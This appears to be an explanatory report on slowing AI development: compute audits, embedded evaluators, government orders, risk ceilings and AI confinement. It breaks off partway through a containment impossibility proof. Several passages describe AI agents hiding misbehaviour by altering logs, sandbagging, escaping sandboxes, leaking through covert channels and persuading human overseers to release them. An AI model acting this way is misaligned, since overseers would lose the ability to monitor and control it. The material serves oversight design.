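The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and, depending on the kind of job, details such as the user, the model, the data and whether the output feeds into training. The log can also include transcripts of AI agents' work.

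Next, the company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, so that an hour on a chip 2.5 times as powerful as an H100 counts as 2.5 hours. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that contribute to capabilities research and those that don't. The company also has to estimate idle capacity, which includes spare chips, chips under repair and new racks that aren't in use yet.

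The third step is disclosure. The company publishes only the totals, which keeps the individual experiments secret. The company in Larsen and Dean's illustration of the 15% cap would publish these totals:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguards that watch for misuse | 4% |
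| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4% |

Customer work that feeds into training also makes models more capable, so a regulator would probably count 66% towards a cap. Without the separate line, a company could hide some of the training data it produces in the figure for customers.

Finally, an auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland divides this into two checks, one that the logged compute was used as claimed and one that no compute is missing from the log. Random sampling works well for the first check. Suppose 5% of the logged chip-hours have a false label. An auditor who picks 59 chip-hours at random and investigates the jobs behind them has a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. If the auditor recognises only half of the false labels, they need about 120 samples for the same chance.

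Sampling the log can't reveal chips the company left out of it. To find those, the auditor has to compare the log with purchases, electricity bills and inspection results. A million chips provide 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the used and idle hours have to add up to that.

The auditor also has to trust the log, which the company's AI agents may be able to change. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and it wants companies to treat the tools that record it as critical to security and protect them accordingly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

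Lifland thinks almost every pacing rule needs audits of this kind, and that publishing them is desirable but less essential. A government could enforce a cap using a confidential report, but competitors would then have to rely on the government's assurance that their rivals were slowing down too.

### Safety research and capabilities research

The classification step is the weakest part of the scheme because much research belongs in both categories. Suppose a team trains a model to find errors in code that other models write. The company can use it to catch a misbehaving agent, which makes its systems safer. It can also use it to grade millions of programming exercises and train a better coding model on the grades. The training job is the same in both cases, and the company may not decide on the second use until months later, so no auditor could reliably classify the job on the day it ran.

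Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute broadly, as any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit they can't give a precise definition, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing outside it greatly improves capabilities. The broad definition makes cheating harder, but under a cap, useful safety research would compete with the next frontier model for the same chips. A narrower definition would protect that research but let more capabilities work escape the cap.

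The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish their safety research, to make mislabelling less profitable. This would also help the auditor. If a company logs a million chip-hours of safety research but its published work accounts for only 100,000, it has to explain the rest. If other developers quickly use a published "safety" method to build more capable models, the regulator learns that the label was wrong, though only afterwards.

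Publication also helps developers who evade the rules. A hidden project can get a method the same day a cooperating company publishes it, which could shorten that company's lead. A regulator could let companies submit their most sensitive results confidentially, but fewer people would then check them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has roughly the access of an employee. Amodei, who committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026, compares it to the way supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators could notice things that taps and meters don't record. For example, they could see that a computing job labelled "safety" came from the team preparing the next frontier model.

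Embedded evaluators can also start earlier than other testers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures.

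METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what access to internal data adds. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's written case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the case inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR later got much more internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

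According to Lorica, METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. That's a sensible concern for anyone who wants to slow takeoff, but a government regulator could receive the unredacted evidence in confidence.

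By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both made arrangements with outside evaluators:

| Company | Evaluator | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people on site, with employee-like access |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Work as an evaluator, details not given |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models could covertly subvert oversight |
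| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests |
| OpenAI | METR | Study of misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of monitoring planned |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of the inside of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the number of METR staff with access. OpenAI presented its four pilots a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one of them.

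OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

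Apollo is at least allowed to explain publicly how such limits affect its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Apollo has already used this right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a definite finding. A company that can narrow an investigation while it is under way keeps considerable control over the result.

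Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access or reporting and no settled funding system. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. An evaluator that depends on a company for future work has a reason to avoid offending it. A government could instead charge all AI companies a fee and assign the evaluators itself.

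The evaluators' published tasks also mostly concern how models behave and whether safeguards work, and few cover how a company divides its compute. To enforce a research cap, evaluators would need to be assigned to check this division and have the right to inspect any job in the log. So far, they can report a problem but can't make the company act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't affect the company's decisions.

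### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers may know things that inspectors don't get to see, such as the purpose of a project, an instruction to relabel jobs or the existence of another site. Barnett and colleagues consider protected channels for whistleblowers technologically ready, since a government could set them up with a law and a secure way to make contact.

Whistleblowers can help governments monitor AI development, but persuading employees to speak is difficult. A small, carefully chosen team may contain nobody who objects, and employees who speak risk their careers and perhaps prosecution. In a state project, telling foreign inspectors could count as treason. A whistleblower's report may also be wrong or malicious, so inspectors need the power to investigate it. OpenAI's limits on publishing what employees tell evaluators make such reports less useful to the public, even if the limits also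 protect legitimate secrets.

### Privacy and the concentration of power

Critics of strict monitoring argue that it would create a danger as serious as the one it is meant to prevent. They reject the comparison with nuclear inspections. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and there is no known technical method for identifying dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy. One critic, who advised the US government on its chip export controls, spent months looking for such a method and concluded that there was probably none.

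Whoever ran a strict system would therefore see much private activity and control a resource that the whole economy needs. Officials could use both against their opponents, and perhaps make their rule permanent. The critic who searched for a method accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers, so the disagreement is about how strict monitoring has to be.

Ansari's findings support the technical part of the objection. Secure chips and cryptographic proofs might one day let a company show it follows a rule without revealing its data, but the versions a regulator would need don't exist yet, and Ansari expects some conflict between privacy and verification to remain. Ansari also cites a warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry.

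Supporters of monitoring reply that it doesn't have to reach most computers. Specialised AI chips sit in large data centres, and only a few companies own enough of them for frontier development. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers. Inspecting large data centres is much less intrusive than searching homes and offices.

This is a good answer for people who use their own computers. It is less reassuring for people who send medical questions or business documents to a model in one of those data centres, because a monitor with full access could read them. To enforce a cap, the monitor usually needs only the total number of chip-hours that go to customers, which reveals nothing about any one of them. But if a company disguises research as customer service, the monitor would need to look at the content to find out. Auditors could limit the loss of privacy by reading only the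 accounts of AI companies and very large customers. Barnett and colleagues also mention AI auditors that would report violations and keep everything else private, but rate their readiness as low.

Some forms of monitoring concentrate more power in government than others. Publishing compute totals gives officials little advantage over the public, but off-switches in every chip would let them shut down a company or a country. Ansari describes proposals to require several governments to approve such steps, though nobody has designed this in detail. The AI Futures Project notes that rules based on risk assessments are more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because the assessments are subjective. A fixed limit on chip-hours gives an official less room to punish an enemy.

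Leaving AI unmonitored could also concentrate power. Barnett and colleagues list this among the main dangers of advanced AI, because a company or state with sole control of far-superhuman systems might not need anyone else's consent. The objection that monitoring could concentrate power is therefore much stronger against a worldwide system of off-switches than against audits of a few large companies.

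The exemption for ordinary computers may not last. A good gaming card can do very roughly 10^14 useful operations a second, so it would need about 32,000 years for a 10^26 FLOP training run. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, then after three years one card would still need about 1,200 years. At the sixtyfold yearly gain that MIRI estimated, it would need less than two months, if it had enough memory. That rate probably won't continue, but owners can also combine their machines, and start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. Barnett and colleagues accept that the exemption might have to end if dangerous AI needed very little compute. A cap that slows the search for better methods would delay that, and so help to avoid monitoring computers in people's homes.

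## Government powers to delay or stop a model

Monitoring can show a government that a company has built something dangerous or broken a limit, but somebody still has to make the company stop. In June 2026 the US government used a law meant for exports to force a frontier model off the market with a single letter. It withdrew the restrictions eighteen days later.

### From a warning to an order

To stop a model, a government needs a trigger, an authority, an order and a penalty. The trigger is the event that allows the government to act, such as a training run above a certain size. The authority, perhaps a minister, an agency or a court, decides whether the trigger has occurred. The order sets out what the company must do, and the penalty must be severe enough that the company is better off obeying.

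A government order that forbids only the release of a model mainly slows impact takeoff, because the company can keep using the model for its own research. To slow capabilities takeoff, the order has to cover internal use of the model or the training of the next one.

Each step also takes time. Hypothetically, evaluators might need two weeks to confirm a dangerous finding, an agency four weeks to decide, and a court six weeks to hear the company's objections. If the company is allowed to keep working during that period, about a quarter of a one-year takeoff passes before it has to stop. An agency that can order an immediate temporary halt loses far less time, but it will also halt harmless models more often.

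Fines may not deter a developer that expects enormous profits or power from reaching superhuman AI first, because it could treat even a large fine as a cost of doing business. Executives would find it harder to dismiss the threat of prison.

### Training size, capability or risk

A government can know the size of a training run before it begins. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A company can't easily dispute this number. But the number of operations is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and it becomes a worse measure as methods improve.

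A trigger based on measured capability is closer to what people worry about. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might still train its model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The group thinks evaluators could probably detect sandbagging by training the model a little more on AI research tasks and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs of it.

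Evaluators can't test a model until the company has done at least part of the training, so this trigger comes too late to prevent the first dangerous run. People may also disagree about what the test results mean. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin around when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, but no standard test can establish that. The group warns that AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that this one has been reached.

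A limit on judged risk takes account of a company's precautions as well as its model. If two companies have equally capable models but only one checks every action its model takes, a risk limit could let the careful company continue, while a limit on compute or capability would treat them the same. A risk limit could also reward a company for choosing a safer algorithm that is ten times less efficient, or for withdrawing a model that tried to pass its own goals on to its successor. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal regime if a government could run it well.

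### A ceiling of 1% a month

The group gives the example of a rule that no company may create more than about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe in any month. Several outside organisations with employee-level access would each estimate the risk, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates.

The figure comes from a deliberately rough calculation. At full speed, AI takes eighteen months to get from fully automated coding to beating top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. The group supposes that good regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies over eighteen months make 54 company-months. If each carries a separate 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

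1 − 0.99^54 = 42%

By the same method, the 75% risk at full speed equals about 2.5% per company per month, so each company would have to reduce its monthly risk by 60% to meet the ceiling.

The calculation keeps the period at eighteen months, although the rule is supposed to slow companies down. If they take twice as long and stay at the ceiling throughout, the total risk rises to 66%. It also rises if more companies reach the frontier:

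| Companies, each at 1% a month | Total risk over 18 months | Total risk over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 66% |
| 5 | 60% | 84% |

To keep the total risk at 40% with three companies over three years, the regulator would have to set the monthly ceiling just under 0.5%. A monthly ceiling can't limit the total risk unless somebody also limits the number of months or keeps lowering the ceiling.

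Even 1% is a very high risk to permit. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the 720 hours of a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times higher, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to stay below 1%, because they would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

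Unlike aviation regulators, who can learn from earlier crashes and near misses, AI assessors have no past takeovers to learn from and have to estimate the danger from models that don't exist yet. Experience would do little to correct their estimates. If they put a company's monthly risk of a catastrophe at 1% and the true figure is 3%, the company still has a 69% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 89% if they are right. Assessors would also have to agree on what they are predicting, including when a takeover counts as irreversible. That might be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only much later, when a billion people are dead.

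With so little evidence to settle the matter, a company can easily dispute the risk estimates. Suppose four assessors with equal weight estimate the monthly risk at 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.2% and 1.9%. The average is 1.1%, which is above the 1% limit, so the company must stop. If it persuades the most worried assessor to say 1.4% instead, the average falls just below 1% and the company may continue. A government could also press an assessor to raise an estimate to hurt a company it dislikes. In either case, it would be very hard to prove that the assessor had given way to pressure, much harder than exposing a false count of chip-hours.

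### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. That week Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as loss of control.

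Two days later, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence for any such access "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg.

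The letter didn't forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic disabled both for all customers because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick didn't explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but the modest fix that followed supports it. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

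On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He wrote in his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that the talks had "yielded significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for government tests and prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

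The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. The Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their use against AI models unprecedented. Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

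This shows that a government can remove a model from the market within hours, even when the developer thinks the decision is wrong. Anthropic's offices, staff and many of its customers were within reach of American law, so the company had strong reason to obey. A developer that the authorities can't find, or that another state protects, would have much less reason to do so.

The order was a weak way to slow takeoff. It limited who could use the two models, but it didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using them for research or training a successor. The suspension lasted only eighteen days, which probably made little difference to that research. A longer one might have slowed it by keeping foreign researchers away from the best tools and cutting the company's revenue.

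Export control law may also be unsuitable for controlling models. The Harvard Law Review points out that nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. If a court decided that it doesn't, the government might lose this power when it needed to use it.

The government also published no standard that a company could meet in advance. Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government and others, but got no warning. The company argued that recalling every model with a narrow flaw of this kind would halt essentially all new releases. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that some observers suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had declared a supply-chain risk in February. House members questioned the Commerce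 Department about the precedent in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A request is even quicker than an order, but OpenAI could have refused.

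### Laws in force

The EU has the clearest standing power to remove a model. Under the AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

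This power concerns models on the European market, so it is much less certain that the Commission could stop a company in California from using an unreleased model to build the next one. A company could also stop selling in Europe for a few months and continue development.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state a summary of each assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These reports could give an early warning, but the law doesn't empower California to halt a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports.

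The United States has state laws that require companies to disclose dangers and a federal export law that can cut off access. Neither gives an agency clear power to stop a dangerous training run.

### Promises and statements

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. A company that broke the pledge would damage its reputation but face no statutory penalty. Heads of state have also issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, but a statement can't authorise a regulator to enter a data centre or stop a training run.

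Anthropic's waiting period and postponed training run are also voluntary, as is its pause in the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei describes all three steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed training mainly to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and improve the model's alignment. A company can begin a voluntary delay without a legal trigger or a hearing, but it can also end the delay at any time.

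### Proposals for new powers

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

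Anthropic circulated a much weaker bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

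Six weeks later Amodei published five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Testers from the government or licensed organisations could block releases and internal training. The law would also require embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day waiting period described earlier. The fifth principle, pacing the frontier, would set capability levels that a company could pass only if its safety and security had improved to match.

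| Proposal | What would trigger action | Who would decide | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence or listed precursor traits | Congress, through the ban itself | Development of such systems |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | A model |
| Amodei's five principles | Failed tests, or capability without matching safety | Government or licensed testers | Release, training and some research uses |

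The ban would require the least judgment from officials once Congress had defined the traits, but Congress would have to get the definitions right from the start. Definitions that were too broad would outlaw useful software, and companies would design their products to avoid any that were too narrow.

The leaked bill gives companies the best protection against arbitrary orders like the one in June. But during a takeoff, regulators would have little chance to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. The model may not exist yet, and a capable model might hide its abilities during a test. By the time a government could convince a court, the company might already be using the model to build its successor.

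Amodei's principles are the more useful of Anthropic's two proposals for slowing takeoff because they would let a government act earlier and reach work inside the company. They would also bind developers under American jurisdiction that don't want to slow down. But the principles are an outline, and much depends on how large an increase in capability a company may make before it has to show better safety, and on who judges whether the safety is good enough. Making that judgment would bring back the problems of a risk ceiling.

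The principles and the leaked bill also differ on state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. He also says a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He says Amodei merely asserts that careful management can make the risks very small. If Mowshowitz is right, a regulator could enforce all five principles and still approve a disastrous model.

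### The employees' letter

Many people who build frontier models want governments to be able to slow development. In late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers.

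In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for an immediate one. OpenAI endorsed this aim in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. The statement commits OpenAI to very little, but preparation is useful even to people who disagree about when to slow down.

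Critics replied that the signers' own employers could simply stop. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the letter concedes that no company or country will slow down unilaterally. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies did. Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

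### Antitrust limits on joint slowdowns

If no company will slow down alone, several could agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get worse products. A court could view an agreement to delay better AI models in much the same way, even if the companies made it for safety.

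On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

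Altman is right about work that a company can do alone, such as testing its models more carefully or postponing a training run. But Anthropic won't adopt a 60-to-90-day waiting period unless its competitors do the same, and a mutual promise of that kind could lead to a lawsuit. Companies may therefore avoid discussing the longer delays, which would matter most.

The government could issue guidance on which safety talks between companies are legal. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) welcomed that idea but opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law. An exemption could let a few large companies agree on prices or keep out new competitors while claiming to protect the public. Guidance is safer for customers, but it might not protect the companies from private lawsuits.

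A law that requires every frontier company to wait avoids most of the problem, because the companies don't need to make an agreement with each other.

### The politics of an order

Getting such a law passed is difficult. In *AI*, Parekh recalls that several technology leaders took only hours to support Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington then called it a hoax. By the end of November, Lotz reported that calls for restrictions were growing and that the balance of power in Washington was about to change.

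Calling a measure a "pause" may reduce support for it. In March 2026, Leicht called a pause "bad policy and worse politics" in *Threading the Needle*, a newsletter on AI policy and politics. Amodei doesn't want one either. A government can impose a waiting period or a cap on research compute without taking a popular product away from the public, because companies can keep selling their existing models. The June order, by contrast, took models away from customers but let research continue.

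Leicht also predicted in May that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". A month later the Commerce Department was deciding which organisations could use Mythos 5. Officials can use such decisions to favour particular companies, so companies have good reason to lobby them. A rule that applies to every company above a published threshold offers fewer opportunities for favouritism and lobbying.

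Governments also have to decide when to act. Those that wait until AI can do nearly all of the research may lose their nerve or find the evidence still in dispute. Acting long before that uses up political support and part of the developers' lead while the models are less dangerous. Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed in August 2026 about whether aggressive slowing should already have begun, but they all favoured trying a moderate version immediately, such as reserving at least 5–20% of compute for safety. This would give companies and regulators some practice before a government needed to issue a more drastic order.

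## Confining an AI system

Boxing, or confinement, restricts the AI system itself, whereas laws and government orders restrict its developers. A company can box its own model without waiting for a law, and AI companies already do this in a loose form. When a model writes code during training or testing, they often run it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the code can reach. Several sandboxes failed in 2026, some because AI agents broke out and others because people had mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

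### The channels of a box

Information can pass in and out of a box through the network, the hardware, stored data and the people who read the output. The network is the most obvious channel. A system on a computer with no network connection can't rent servers, send messages or upload a copy of itself. But programmers, human or AI, constantly need software that other people have written, so owners tend to allow at least one connection for downloads.

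Hardware includes any robot or laboratory instrument the system controls, as well as the computer it runs on. When two programs share a computer, a heavy load from one slows the other, and that change in speed can carry a signal.

Stored data is anything that remains after a task ends, such as files, logs and the system's memory. One copy of a system can leave a message there for another copy. The model's weights are also stored data, and anyone who obtained them could run the model without any confinement.

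The people who read the output may act on the system's advice, run its code or decide to open the box.

| Channel | A tight setting | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to other computers | Online research, software downloads, most customers |
| Hardware | Separate machines and no physical equipment | Cheap shared computing, laboratory experiments |
| Stored data | Nothing kept after a task ends | Long projects, learning from earlier work |
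| People | A few trained readers and very short answers | Most of the useful output |

A system with all four channels closed would be very safe but useless. An output is useful only if somebody does something differently because of it, so it is also a way for the system to influence the world. People will take a medicine that a boxed system designs, and they will run a program that it writes, perhaps without understanding every line of the code.

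The owner can reduce this influence by accepting less information. Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2015 survey, proposed in 2012 that a confined AI should answer only yes or no, so that each answer carries one bit. Twenty answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, which might be enough to choose the best of many medicines that people had already designed. But a 1,000-line program contains roughly 300,000 bits, so the owner would need about that many questions to extract it, and the program would be as dangerous as if the system had handed it over directly.

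### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of confining a program is older than the worry about superintelligence. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A modern example is a program that calculates tax. The customer wants the answer but doesn't want the program to pass the data to its author.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program can write to storage that its author later reads. It can hide information in a legitimate channel, such as the amount of the bill for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on the computer's speed.

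The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. A more usable rule is transitivity, which requires that any program a confined program calls also be confined unless the customer trusts it. To block the remaining leaks, the customer determines what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system enforces this, slowing the program down if necessary.

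The idea that tightly confining a program slows the computer is about fifty years old. Lampson admitted that enforcement might take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry as a less demanding alternative. Two years later, according to the summary of a Purdue University lecture, Steven Lipner found that closing the storage and legitimate channels takes few resources, but that closing the covert ones seems to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

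Lampson's problem leaves out the hardest part of boxing an AI, which is protecting the user from it. His confined program is allowed to tell its caller anything, because the caller supplied the data and only wants to keep it from others. A perfect solution to Lampson's problem would stop a model from contacting anyone except its user, but the model could still talk the user into something harmful or supply software with a hidden flaw.

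### Virtual worlds and oracles

The philosopher David Chalmers took up this harder problem in 2010. Developers could create AI inside a virtual world, a simulated environment with its own laws, and study it there before giving it access to the real one. Chalmers called the ideal version, from which nothing escapes, a "leakproof singularity". (Singularity here means an intelligence explosion.)

He concluded that the ideal is unattainable. The virtual world is useful only if somebody observes it, and whatever they observe has already leaked out. A superintelligence that could talk to its observers might promise to cure diseases if they released it, and with enough knowledge of human psychology it would find an argument that worked. Developers would therefore also have to keep information from leaking in. They couldn't talk to the system or let it read about people, and even quirks in the design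 of the virtual world might give it clues.

Today's language models fail this second condition because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly escape, but that boxes might hold earlier, weaker systems long enough for people to study them. Developers could then allow a little communication at first and more later.

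In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a more modest design called an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. This removes many of the ways an AI could affect the world, but an oracle can still influence the people who read its answers. They recommended physical confinement in every case, though they didn't think it would be enough to make an oracle safe. They found the other methods of control insufficient, problematic or even dangerous, and warned against naively relying on a virtual world. They still considered an oracle safer than an AI that acts freely, because confinement gives the owner more ways to control it.

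Bostrom later suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This would catch an error or a lie that came from only one oracle. It would work less well if the oracles had learned the same fault from similar training, or if they could coordinate their answers.

Some AI safety researchers add that even a perfectly confined oracle doesn't solve the problem for long, since another organisation may build a similar system without a box. They think the useful question is what the sole owner of an oracle could achieve in, say, six months. The industry has mostly moved towards agents that write and run software, which need far more open channels than an oracle does.

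### The impossibility proof

An owner who can't close every channel might instead check whether each program is safe before running it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) proves that no such check can be correct for every program.

The proof starts by supposing that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and any input, the checker always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people. Now take any harmless program T with an input I, and build a new program with two steps:

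1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. If T finishes, do something that harms people.

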